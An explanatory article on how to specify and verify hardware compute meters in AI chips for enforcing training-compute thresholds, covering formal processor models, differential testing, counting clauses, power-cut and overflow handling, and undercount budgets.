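# Verifying that compute-monitoring hardware in AI chips behaves as specified

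## The links between a specification and a working chip

Compute-monitoring hardware is circuitry that measures how much work an AI chip does and reports the total to someone other than the chip's owner. Interest in it comes from rules that apply only above a certain amount of computation, which is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of fractional numbers. The American Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements on AI, also uses a compute threshold, above which somebody has to check that the computation does not break the agreement.

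Proposals for compute-monitoring hardware aim to provide firmer evidence of a developer's total compute use than the developer's own declaration. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a basic scheme in which a meter in the chip counts some sign of activity, such as clock cycles. The chip signs the count with a private key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the count came from that chip. Nobody seems to have built a complete version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes.

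Suppose such a chip exists and signs a statement that it did 10^21 FLOP in September (about 390 trillion a second). The *prover* is the party whose chips are being examined, such as a company or a state. The *verifier* is the party that needs convincing and has no reason to take the prover's word. The signature identifies the chip that reported the number, but it doesn't show that the number is right. Ten thousand chips working at that rate will pass 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. If every meter misses half the work, the signed reports will all be valid but will add up to only about 5 × 10^25, well under the old US threshold of 10^26.

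So the verifier has to ask whether the chip itself behaves as its specification requires. The specification is a statement, in prose or formal notation, of what the chip must do.

### Some chip vocabulary

A program reaches a processor as a string of instructions. The instruction set architecture (ISA) defines what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, the processor's small, fast storage slots. *Testing Processors* (Moore, 2019), a Cambridge lecture, describes the architecture reference as the contract between hardware and software. Its example, from the manual of the British processor designer Arm, is the instruction "Compare and Branch on Nonzero", which reads one register. If the register holds anything but zero, the processor jumps to another place in the program; otherwise it continues with the next instruction. The ISA does not prescribe circuits, so two chips with quite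 different internal designs can both implement it.

The circuits come from the register-transfer-level (RTL) design, source code that specifies what value each register stores at every clock tick. In a counter, the main line of code might add 1 to `count` whenever a matrix operation finishes. Software tools turn the code into a layout, and a factory turns the layout into silicon, where `count` is a row of perhaps 32 or 64 storage cells. A manufacturing defect can leave one of those cells stuck at zero even when the source code is correct.

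Firmware is the low-level software that runs inside the chip and controls it. For example, a firmware routine might read `count` every hour, send it to be signed, and reset it to zero.

A performance counter is a hardware register that counts events for debugging and tuning. RISC-V, an open ISA, has one called `minstret`, which counts completed instructions. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical description of RISC-V in which each instruction returns whether it completed, and that result is used to update `minstret`. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 AI chip already has counters for FLOPs, memory accesses and power consumption, which designers could adapt for governance. A governance meter, however, has to work even though the chip's owner may want a false reading, which isn't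 a concern when engineers use a counter for tuning.

### From the written text to the signed number

Six things lie between an agreed rule and the number that reaches the verifier: a written specification, a formal model, an RTL design, a manufactured chip, its firmware and the signed report. A formal model is a description of the chip's behaviour precise enough for a computer to execute or reason about. Each of the six is supposed to match the ones next to it, but any adjacent pair can differ.

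Problems can start in the written specification, which may not cover a case that matters, such as whether an operation counts if an error interrupts it halfway. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year effort to turn Arm's manuals into something a machine could run. Some behaviour was described only in English sentences scattered across the documentation. The main unpleasant surprise was the difficulty of specifying "something as apparently simple as a register". Most register fields were easy to describe because they have a fixed value, have no use yet or just hold whatever a program last wrote there. But 68 fields in one of the two architectures behaved in subtler ways, including timers that change on every clock cycle. A usage counter is also this kind of field, and Reid found such fields error-prone to specify.

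Translating a written specification into a formal model introduces errors. The best account of these comes from work on Viper, a deliberately simple microprocessor that Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed in the 1980s for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. The establishment had a group at Cambridge work on proving Viper correct. Cohn, who did the proofs, admits in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) to having swapped the names of two lines when turning a block diagram into logic. The flawed description still produced plausible-looking results, and the mistake was found only through an unsystematic inspection rather late in the proof. Omissions in a specification also carry over into the formal model. Viper's top-level specification didn't cover what happens when an operator resets the machine, so no proof against it could show that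 Viper resets properly. The same gap would be serious in a compute meter, since a reset is an obvious way to lose a count.

The RTL design is often written independently of the formal model, and different people may have produced the two from their own readings of the same text. Cohn reports errors in two of Viper's formal descriptions that did not appear in the finished chips, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. This was lucky for Viper's users, but it also means that the proofs were only informally connected to the chips, and a correction to the model would not necessarily have been made in the chips.

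Manufacturing defects, such as a stuck cell, can make the silicon differ from the RTL. Moore separates manufacturing tests, which look for such defects, from functional tests, which check whether the design complies with the ISA. A chip can pass either kind of test and fail the other. The factory may also have made a different design from the one the verifier read.

Firmware can read the wrong register or clear the counter before saving its value. The chip's owner may also load different firmware after the chip has passed every test. The signed report is reliable only if the signing key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can sign any number without tampering with the meter.

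### Three activities that share a name

People who work on different parts of this chain all say "verification", and they mean different things by it.

To a logician it means proving a property of a model. The result can be beyond dispute and still be beside the point, as two lines are enough to show:

```
Model:  count := count + 1               (count is any whole number)
Chip:   count := (count + 1) mod 2^32    (count has 32 bits)
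```

A simple induction proves that the model, starting from zero, shows exactly *n* after *n* operations, because the claim holds at zero and each operation adds one to both the count and *n*. The chip's 32-bit register, however, wraps round to zero after 4,294,967,296 operations, so after five billion it reads 705,032,704. The proof is valid for the model, whose counter has no upper limit, but it doesn't apply to the chip.

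*Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (2020) cites successful attacks on formally verified software whose underlying processor model was unsound. In one, researchers used the processor's caches (small memories that hold copies of recently used data) to break the protections of a hypervisor, the software that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine. The hypervisor's proof had assumed a processor without caches.

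The second activity is therefore testing a formal model against hardware to check its faithfulness, meaning its agreement with the real device it describes. Researchers often call this validation, but Moore notes that engineers commonly say "verification" when they mean thorough testing. Where the RTL design is open to inspection, researchers can go further and prove that the model matches it. Such a proof is much stronger than testing, but it covers only the source code. As Cohn points out, people can observe and measure a physical chip, but proof applies only to descriptions of it.

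In diplomacy and regulation, verification means establishing that a state or company is keeping to the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the word in this sense and shows that verifying compliance can depend on verifying the chip, because software checks run securely on AI hardware only if nobody has compromised the hardware or software. Even if every chip works as specified, a state or company can break the rules by doing forbidden work on undeclared chips or, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, by reporting on only some of the devices in a training run.

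A chip verified in one sense can be misleadingly advertised as verified in another. Promotional material for Viper advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. Another advertisement claimed a proof at the level of the logic gates, where, to Cohn's knowledge, nobody had done a formal proof. A verifier who hears that a meter is "formally verified" should ask which two descriptions the proof relates, and what evidence shows that the silicon matches the lower-level one.

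### Which side gets corrected

The standard way to compare a model with a chip is differential testing, which gives two systems the same input and compares their results. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) presents the classic account, developed while testing compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Someone writing a processor test by hand can work out that loading 41 and adding 1 should give 42, but nobody can work out the right answers for millions of random tests. Differential testing makes this unnecessary, because people only need to examine the tests on which the two systems disagree.

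In a typical round of processor testing, the tester picks an instruction and some starting values, loads the same values into the model and the chip, executes the instruction on both, and compares the resulting registers and memory. McKeeman warns that two systems can differ and both be correct if the standard leaves the choice open, and ISAs leave many choices open. Arm's manuals label certain instructions "UNPREDICTABLE", and a processor that reaches one may do almost anything that its current privileges allow. If the standard does specify the result, a mismatch means that at least one of the model and the chip is wrong, but the test alone doesn't show which.

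When a model and a chip disagree, many researchers treat the chip as correct and change the model. This makes sense for reasoning about software, which requires an accurate description of the chips people own, quirks included. *InSPECtor* (2026), for example, describes tools that run the same test cases on real processors and on emulators built from the processor descriptions in Ghidra, a program for analysing machine code. The resulting fixes go into the descriptions. Reid lists two earlier models of Arm processors that researchers tested against real processors, one with 8,400 tests and the other with 281,307. *The x86isa Books* (2017) describes a formal model of Intel-style processors that runs fast enough for users to check it against a real chip, at about 3.3 million instructions a second in its simpler mode.

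In differential testing, chip designers compare a processor with a "golden" model and treat any mismatch as a fault in the hardware. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware fuzzing (testing with large amounts of machine-generated input), covers tools that do this to finished commercial processors, and says their findings challenge the old assumption that such processors faithfully implement their instruction set architectures. The method's weakness is that it assumes the golden model has no bugs. *LACE* (2026), a system in which language models add new instructions to RISC-V processors, avoids differential testing partly because that assumption is unrealistic when a language model wrote the golden model.

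When a chip and a formal model disagree, a verifier needs to count the mismatch against the chip, as the chip's designers do. Yet most formal models are trusted because they agree with chips, which makes them a poor basis for judging chips. Armstrong and colleagues report that researchers had checked some of the many earlier hand-written models against hardware, to varying degrees, but had tied none to a vendor's own reference model. Suppose a processor stops counting in its low-power mode, and a conscientious modeller notices the mismatch and adds the exception to the model. The model now matches the chip more closely and every later test passes, but the undercount has become part of the standard.

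Arm's project comes closest to avoiding this problem, because its model grew out of the vendor's own specification and Arm used it to find bugs in processors under development. Even there, Reid calls testing specifications "a two-way street". One test failure came from a disagreement between the manual's English text and its pseudocode. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's simulator followed the English, and somebody had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects ruled that the pseudocode was right, so the English text, the simulator and the test all had to change.

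When a chip and its specification disagreed, Arm could settle which was right by asking colleagues who wanted the same outcome. A prover and a verifier have no such colleagues, and if the architects work for the prover, they could easily claim after a mismatch that the chip was right all along. The two sides would have to agree before testing which text prevails and who interprets it. They would also have to write some of that text themselves, since Reid's specification work does not cover performance monitoring.

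### Honest error and deliberate deviation

Most of the failures described so far could happen without bad intent. The swapped line names, the stuck cell and the counter that wraps too early are honest errors, and the people who make such errors generally want to hear about them. The industry puts enormous effort into finding them. Reid cites an estimate that testing takes more than 80 per cent of the engineering work on a new processor.

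A deliberate deviation is a departure from the specification that someone introduced on purpose and wants to keep. For example, the meter might stop whenever a particular 64-bit number appears in a register. A rare input or state that sets off the departure is called a hidden trigger. Honest errors tend to occur where a design is complicated, and testers know to look there, but someone adding a trigger can study the tests first and put it somewhere they don't cover. Trying every 64-bit value in a single register would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second, so passing random tests is decent evidence against common mistakes but almost no evidence against a hidden trigger. O'Gara and colleagues therefore ask for mechanisms that can withstand skilled and well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

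It is hard to tell from a chip whether a flaw is deliberate. A 32-bit counter where the specification asked for 64 bits might be a mistake, and a prover who wanted an undercount would do well to choose a flaw that looks like one. The reported total is wrong either way, but intent affects how hard the verifier has to look, and where. A company that rents or buys its chips from Nvidia takes no part in the RTL design and would have to interfere later, with the firmware, the key or the physical device. A state that designs and manufactures its own chips could interfere at every link, including the ones that a buyer's tests do not cover.

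## Writing a usage-reporting specification that can be tested

Suppose a specification's only requirement is that "the chip reports its compute", and a tester runs a program that multiplies a trillion pairs of numbers and adds up the products. One chip reports 1 trillion operations. A second reports 2 trillion, because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A third reports 1.02 trillion, because it repeated some of the work after an error and counted it again. All three manufacturers can claim that their chip met the specification. The specification also sets no deadline, so the manufacturer of a chip that sent its report a year later could claim the same.

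The tester can't fail any of these chips, because the sentence rules nothing out. A testable clause gives a starting point, an event and the reading that must follow. For example, a clause could cover the matrix unit, the part of an AI chip that multiplies matrices, which is most of the work of training a model. (Nvidia calls its version a tensor core.) The clause could require that if the meter shows *c* and the matrix unit then completes *n* instructions, the meter shows *c* + *n*. A chip that shows *c* + *n* − 1 fails, however the tester interprets "compute".

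### The thresholds in force

The rule a meter serves determines what it should count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for such models. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

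In the United States, California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Illinois and New York use the same threshold in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These rules rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on reported training compute in the EU, the US or the UK. The laws also lack the detail a circuit designer would need. Neither California's text nor the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an operation. The most detailed guidance is in an annex to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose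 AI models*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Deciding what counts

A matrix unit performs multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two operations under the usual definition of a FLOP. The Commission's shortcut for large language models uses the same convention to estimate training compute as about 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For each token, the forward pass through the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 per parameter. A meter that counted each multiply-add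 as one operation would read 10^25 when the legal total was already 2 × 10^25.

Chips can also do the same multiplication on 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, trading precision for speed. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision. The American state laws also include integer operations, so a meter wired only to the floating-point circuits would miss any training done in 8-bit integers. Taken literally, the state laws even cover the integer arithmetic a processor uses to calculate memory addresses, which few people would call training compute. A sensible clause would count arithmetic on matrix data in every format and exclude address calculations. It could also require a subtotal for each format, in case the rules change.

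Some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero. If half the entries in a matrix are zeros, such a chip may do only half the multiplications and still produce the right answer. The Commission's annex does not mention this case. Counting the skipped operations as if the chip had done them makes testing easier, since the correct count then depends only on the size of the matrices. It also protects the prover's secrets a little, because a count that varied with the zeros would reveal something about the model. However, it overstates the work the chip did, by up to a factor of two in this example.

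Aborted instructions are harder to write a counting rule for. An instruction may stop partway, perhaps because its data isn't in memory yet, and start again later. The specification can safely count only completed instructions if it also requires any instruction that doesn't complete to leave the registers and memory as they were. Without that requirement, a programmer could let a matrix instruction compute most of its result, force an error and keep the partial results without adding to the count. If the designers can't guarantee that aborted instructions leave the registers and memory unchanged, the meter should count every attempt. An instruction that completes twice counts twice, since the chip can't determine whether the program needed the repeat.

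A meter on the matrix unit misses matrix multiplication done on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which are slower at it. The specification must either require a second counter or state the top speed of everything the meter doesn't cover.

### The example meter

The numbers from here on come from a made-up device, the example meter. It sits in a chip whose matrix unit does up to 10^15 operations a second. Each matrix instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-8 one, which takes 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 multiply-adds, or 4,096 operations. The meter adds 1 to a 64-bit register each time one of these instructions completes. Every hour, the chip signs a usage report, which states how much work it has done.

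The meter counts instructions because a count of single operations would soon overflow. A 64-bit register has about 1.8 × 10^19 different values, so at 10^15 operations a second it would overflow after about 5.1 hours. Counting instructions makes it last 4,096 times as long, or about 2.4 years.

Even that may be too short. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in use for around three years, so a chip that ran constantly at full capacity could overflow its meter while still in service. At the 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the meter would take 4.8 years to overflow. If the register wrapped round to zero, the record would lose about 7.6 × 10^22 operations, which is roughly what the Commission estimates for training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters.

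A designer free to choose the register width would use a wider one, since 80 bits would last 38 years even when counting single operations. The example meter keeps the more usual 64 bits, so its specification needs an overflow clause. When the count reaches its maximum, it stays there, every later report carries a warning flag, and the verifier treats further work as uncounted until both sides have attended a reset.

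### Clauses that a test can break

The remaining requirements are safety clauses, meaning statements of what must never happen to the count. They are short enough to write formally:

```
c(t)     the count at time t
n(t, u)  matrix instructions completed after t, up to and including u

1. While the power stays on and the count is below its maximum:
      c(u) = c(t) + n(t, u)
2. For any t earlier than u, whatever happens in between:
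      c(u) >= c(t)
3. For any instruction i that a workload can run:
      count after i = count before i + 1   if i is a matrix

instruction that completes
      count after i = count before i       otherwise
4. After a power cut:
      first count after start-up >= last count before the cut
5. Report k gives start(k), end(k), c(start(k)) and c(end(k)),
      and start(k+1) = end(k)
```

Clause 1 requires the count to be accurate, and the other clauses are of little use without it. A broken counter that always reads zero never decreases, can't be changed by the workload, and keeps its value through any number of power cuts. Clause 2 is still useful because a verifier can check it from outside the chip by comparing two reports, whereas checking clause 1 requires knowing how many instructions the chip completed.

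Under clause 3, the workload (any program that the chip's user runs) may change the count only by doing the work. Ordinary performance counters violate this clause because users can control and reset them directly. O'Gara and colleagues ask for *secure meters*, whose values are outside the user's control and which nobody can reset except in permitted circumstances, such as when a licence is renewed. That exception would conflict with clause 2. One way to avoid the conflict is to give the licence its own register, which a renewal may reset without changing the lifetime count. The attended reset at overflow then remains the only exception to clause 2.

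They would also have secure meters count total instructions, memory traffic and data sent off the chip. The extra counts would help with cross-checking. If a chip moves data at full speed for a month while its matrix count barely rises, the mismatch needs an explanation.

Clause 5 rules out firmware that resets the count to zero after each hourly reading, because any instruction that completes between the reading and the reset is not counted. At full speed, a delay of one microsecond misses about 244,000 instructions, or a billion operations. This is a tiny fraction of an hour's work, but someone who controls the firmware could make the delay longer. Reporting opening and closing readings of a counter that is not reset between reports avoids the problem. It also makes a lost report less serious, because the next report's opening reading is the same as the lost report's closing reading.

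The reports need timestamps from a trustworthy clock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow a chip's clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. If the clock records only an hour when 70 minutes have passed, the count is still correct but the reports arrive late. This may be detectable on a busy chip. The example chip can complete at most 8.8 × 10^14 matrix instructions in an hour, so a higher count in an hourly report means that the clock or the counter is wrong. A chip can't report while it is switched off, so its first report after start-up has to cover the whole gap. The clock therefore has to keep running while the chip is off, perhaps on a battery inside the chip's sealed enclosure.

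### Keeping the count through a power cut

Clause 4 is the hardest to meet in practice, because the fast memory that holds a running count loses its contents when the power fails. O'Gara and colleagues use the term *monotonic counter* for a counter that can only go up, resists tampering and keeps its value while the chip is off. They consider flash memory, which holds data without power, a likely place to store that value. But flash is slow to write and wears out, so the example meter, whose count changes up to 244 billion times a second, cannot save every change. A block of flash that could take 100,000 rewrites would last 11 years at one save an hour but only 69 days at one save a minute.

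The proposed compromise is to save the count once an hour and add a capacitor, a component that stores a little electric charge. When the power fails, the capacitor runs the circuit just long enough to save the latest count. If somebody disables the capacitor, each power cut can erase the record of up to 3.6 × 10^18 operations, an hour's worth.

One such loss hardly matters, because it is less than half a per cent of the 10^21 operations that a busy chip might do in a month. But an operator could cut the power in the 59th minute of every hour. The meter would then never save anything, and each report after start-up would show no work. A clause that allows "the loss of at most one hour's count" would permit this, because it doesn't limit the number of cuts.

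O'Gara and colleagues also describe a defence without a capacitor, in which the meter rounds the count up by a fixed amount at each start-up. They think designs without a capacitor are unsuitable for an exact count of arithmetic operations, but a verifier who is worried about undercounting doesn't need an exact count. If the example meter saves hourly and adds 8.8 × 10^14 instructions at every start-up, which is the most it could have lost, clause 4 holds however often the operator cuts the power. The meter will then overcount the prover's usage. For a chip that does 10^21 operations a month, one restart adds about 0.4 per cent to the count, and a restart every day adds about 11 per cent. An honest prover might well prefer to have a capacitor as well, with the rounding applied only when the final save has failed.

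Power can also fail during a save and leave a half-written number in the flash. The chip can recover from this if it keeps two copies, always overwrites the older one, and can detect a damaged copy. The test for clause 4 should therefore include thousands of power cuts at varied moments, many of them in the middle of a write. For rare events such as licence activations, O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one tiny fuse per event. A fuse would also make a good permanent record of each attended reset.

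### From chip totals to one model's training compute

The law's thresholds apply to the compute used to train one model, while a meter counts the operations of one chip. Training a model may take thousands of chips, each of which may also work on other models, so even a meter that satisfied every clause of the specification would not measure a model's training compute.

Some of a chip's work doesn't count toward the legal training total. This includes serving customers, and the Commission also lets developers leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments. They may also leave out recomputation, a common way of saving memory in which the chip discards intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it does about 8 × *P* × *D* operations, but the legal figure stays at 6 × *P* × *D*. The meter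 then reads a third too high, and the matrix instructions alone don't identify the second forward pass as a repeat.

Other work counts toward training compute even though it doesn't look like training. If a developer has a model generate 100 private samples of training text and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100. California and Illinois both include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a finished model). A company that fine-tunes another developer's model therefore starts from a total that its own chips never recorded. In the EU, that company generally takes on a provider's duties if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

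Meter readings do set an upper limit on training compute, because a group of chips can't have put more operations into any single model than their meters recorded in total. If 1,000 chips report a total of 10^24 operations over a year, no model trained only on those chips in that year has used 10^25. This may be enough to rule out a training run of that size at a small company, but not at the largest developers. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier training cluster at more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. At 10^21 operations each per month, that many chips reach 10^26 in a month even if they only answer customers' questions.

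To say more, the verifier needs the total broken down by job. The developer's software would presumably supply the job labels, and it could mislabel training as customer service. The meter would still limit false reporting, because the labelled amounts have to add up to the signed total. The meter would also replace the average utilisation figure, which is the weakest number in the Commission's hardware-based method. That method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, and the Commission's worked examples assume a utilisation of 50 per cent.

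A meter should report plain counts and leave the comparison with a threshold to the verifier, because legal definitions and thresholds may change. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. This may bring the law closer to what a meter can measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26.

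### How much undercounting to accept

The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. So a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The margin is meant for honest estimates made under difficult conditions, often before training has finished. A verifier who doesn't trust the prover should assume that it will use every permitted error in full and in the same direction, and should add up the worst cases.

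Consider 10,000 chips with the example meter over 30 days. Suppose that the arithmetic units outside each chip's matrix unit can do 5 × 10^13 operations a second, a twentieth of the matrix unit's speed, and that the agreement tolerates up to 100 chips that send no reports because of faults.

| Source of undercount | Assumption | Most operations missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the matrix unit | All 10,000 chips do it non-stop | 1.3 × 10^24 |
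| Power cuts | The meter rounds up at every start-up | 0 |
| Silent chips | 100 chips run at full speed | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Without the rounding, the figure in the second row could be as high as 2.6 × 10^25, the most the matrix units can do in a month.

The verifier has to set this budget as a fixed amount for every month that the chips are running, not as a percentage of the reported count. A prover who left the matrix units idle and trained slowly on the other units would report zero, so a percentage allowance would also be zero. For a one-month training run, adding 1.6 × 10^24 to the reported total is tolerable, because it only means that the verifier starts asking questions at a reported 8.4 × 10^24 instead of 10^25. But the allowance grows each month and reaches 10^25 by itself after about six and a half months. From then on, the reports can't show that the prover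 stayed under the EU threshold, even if they all report zero usage.

Most of that allowance comes from the units that the meter doesn't cover. A second counter on those units would cut the allowance to 2.6 × 10^23 a month, and reaching 10^25 would then take more than three years. Without the second counter, tightening the limit on silent chips from 100 to 10 would delay reaching 10^25 by only about a month.

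## Choosing or building a formal model of the processor

The example meter's count must rise by one each time a matrix instruction completes. To predict the correct count after a given program, a tester has to know which instructions the processor will run and which of them will complete. For all but the shortest programs, the tester needs a formal model that a computer can run.

### One instruction in full

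A formal model of an ISA lists everything a program can see, such as registers and memory, and gives a rule for how each instruction changes them. The rule below is simplified from one in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an Arm processor. It adds a constant to a 64-bit register and sets four flags, single bits that later instructions can test.

```
ADDS d, n, k     (add the constant k to register n, put the result in register d)

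sum    := unsigned(R[n]) + unsigned(k)     (exact, so it may need 65 bits)
result := sum mod 2^64

N := top bit of result
Z := 1 if result = 0, otherwise 0
C := 1 if sum >= 2^64, otherwise 0
V := 1 if signed(R[n]) + signed(k) differs from signed(result), otherwise 0

R[d] := result
PC   := PC + 4                             (address of the next instruction)
```

`unsigned` and `signed` are two ways of reading the same bits. In an 8-bit register, 11111111 means 255 if unsigned and −1 if signed. Adding 1 to it gives 00000000 and sets Z and C, but not V, because 0 is the correct signed result. Adding 1 to 01111111 (127) gives 10000000, which is −128 if signed, so N and V are both set.

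The full rule has awkward special cases for register 31. Reading it gives the stack pointer (the address of the program's scratch space), but writing to it changes the stack pointer only in the variant of addition that doesn't set the flags. The rule also depends on many helper rules, which check permissions and pick the right copy of a register. While the model booted Linux, each instruction made about 800 helper calls on average.

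All this makes models slow. Armstrong and colleagues' Arm model ran about 53,000 instructions a second on a desktop processor. Arm's validation suite for 64-bit processors runs more than 2.5 billion instructions, which would take about 13 hours at that speed.

### Translating the maker's specification

Arm's manuals already define most instructions in pseudocode, which Reid, in *Verifying against the official ARM specification*, calls "almost parseable, almost type checkable and almost executable". Fixing the syntax and type errors meant changing about 12 per cent of the over 50,000 lines of pseudocode for the two architectures Reid worked on. In some places an English comment stood in for the code, and the simplest comments often turned out to cover complicated cases.

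Reid then ran the specification on the validation suite, the programs Arm uses to test its own processors. The specification passed every test of individual instructions and at least 98 per cent of the tests in each category of system behaviour. Those results exclude the debug and multiprocessor tests, which make up just under half of the total. The suite also had gaps. One floating-point test used inputs that gave +0.0 but none that gave −0.0, so it never exercised one branch of the rounding rules.

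Armstrong and colleagues translated Arm's specification into Sail, a language designed for ISA models. Sail's tools can turn one model into both a fast emulator and definitions for proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. The translation was mostly automatic. In the fuller of two versions, which Arm had not published, they had to change only 525 of about 30,000 lines.

Armstrong and colleagues also had access to Arm's validation suite, which by then had more than 30,000 programs. They ran the 15,400 that avoided features their translation could not yet handle. Of these, 24 failed on the Sail model but passed on Arm's original, half of them because of the square root operation. This is a good record, but the excluded features included vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once and are the part of an ordinary processor's work most like an AI chip's. The model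 could also start a 2016 version of Linux but had trouble with more recent versions, for reasons they had not fully diagnosed. Later that year, *Fixing the Foundations with Semantics and Capabilities* (Sewell, 2019) listed a Sail model of a newer Arm architecture that had 125,000 lines and ran at about 200,000 instructions a second.

A translated model is the best starting point for judging a chip, because it gives the maker's own account of what the chip should do. But the verifier then depends on the maker's help. Arm had not released its tests publicly, and Armstrong, Bauereiss and their colleagues could use them partly because their teammate Reid worked at Arm. Any mistake in the specification also carries over into the model. If the chip's designers followed the same faulty sentence, the chip will match the model and pass the test.

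### Writing a model by hand

If the processor's maker provides only a manual, someone has to write the model, which is manageable for a small architecture. Armstrong and colleagues wrote their Sail model of RISC-V by hand in about 5,000 lines. The model could start Linux and passed all 181 available tests for the instructions it covered, but it left out floating-point arithmetic. Sail specifications of RISC-V processors have remained in use since. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) connects one to the tools engineers use to prove properties of chip designs.

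Intel-style processors are much harder to model. *The x86isa Books* describes a hand-written model of around 60,000 lines that covered a little over 400 operation codes in 2017. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) presented the most complete model of its time in *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture*. They wrote it in K, a framework that produces an interpreter and proof tools from a set of rules. It covers 3,155 instruction variants, counting adding a register and adding a constant as separate variants of one instruction. They took about 60 per cent of the rules from an earlier project and wrote the rest from Intel's manual. The work took eight person-months in total.

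Dasgupta and colleagues tested the rules on more than 7,000 inputs, each a full set of values for the registers, flags and memory. They ran each instruction on the model and on real Intel Xeon processors and compared the results. They also ran 1,548 test programs written for the GCC compiler, comparing the model with the processors after every instruction. The results always matched, although the GCC programs used only about 30 per cent of the instruction variants.

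The tests on single instructions exposed errors in Intel's manual, which Intel acknowledged. For example, one shift instruction seemed from the manual to depend on the lowest 100 bits of a register, but the hardware used 128. A verifier who relied on a model copied from the manual would have failed every untampered chip on that instruction. The tests also caught an incorrect rule in the earlier project that simplified *x* + 0 to *x*. When *x* is −0.0, adding +0.0 gives +0.0, not *x*.

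One known error remained in the K model: it rounded a fused multiply-add after the multiplication as well as at the end, when it should round only at the end. With two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 should give 0.09, but rounding the product to 1.7 first gives 0.1. This would be a serious error in a model of a matrix unit's arithmetic. It matters less for a usage meter, because it can change the number of instructions the chip completes only if the program uses the result to decide what to do next.

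The K model's more serious omissions for a meter are decoding, the step that works out which instruction a string of bits stands for, and exceptions, the errors that can stop an instruction partway. Without these, it can't be used to determine whether an unfamiliar string of bits is a matrix instruction, or whether an instruction that ran into an error completed. The RISC-V model covers both decoding and exceptions, so it would be a better base for a meter even though it has no floating-point arithmetic.

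Even carefully hand-written models need testing. *InSPECtor* reports more than 38,920 mismatches between real processors and five sets of Ghidra's processor descriptions, caused by 125 separate bugs. The work is also ongoing, because Intel's manual grows by about 100 pages a year, according to a poster on *libLISA* by Craaijo, Verbeek and Ravindran (2024).

A model also has to leave open what the manual leaves open. After the instruction `andn`, an Intel-style chip may set one of its flags to 0, set it to 1 or leave it unchanged. Dasgupta and colleagues found one existing tool that always set the flag to 0 and another that always left it unchanged. Their own model marks the flag as undefined, so it accepts any of the three results. A verifier's model should treat flags like this one the same way, or it will report correct chips as faulty, but it should never mark the count as undefined.

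### Inferring a model from the chip

Strata, the earlier project that Dasgupta and colleagues drew on, worked out many of its rules by experiment. It began with a small set of instructions that people had already described. For each new instruction, it ran a real processor on test inputs and searched for a sequence of known instructions that gave the same outputs. If it found two such sequences that were not equivalent, a solver produced an input on which they differed, and Strata added that input to its tests. Strata produced rules for 1,905 instruction variants. When Dasgupta and colleagues added 58 more known instructions, it learned 70 new ones in 20 minutes and then nothing more in two days.

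Craaijo and colleagues' tool goes further because it doesn't need a human-written list of instructions to start from. *libLISA* (2024) reports a model with more than 118,000 groups of instructions. The team modeled five machines, compared the models, and found instructions that appear in no manual.

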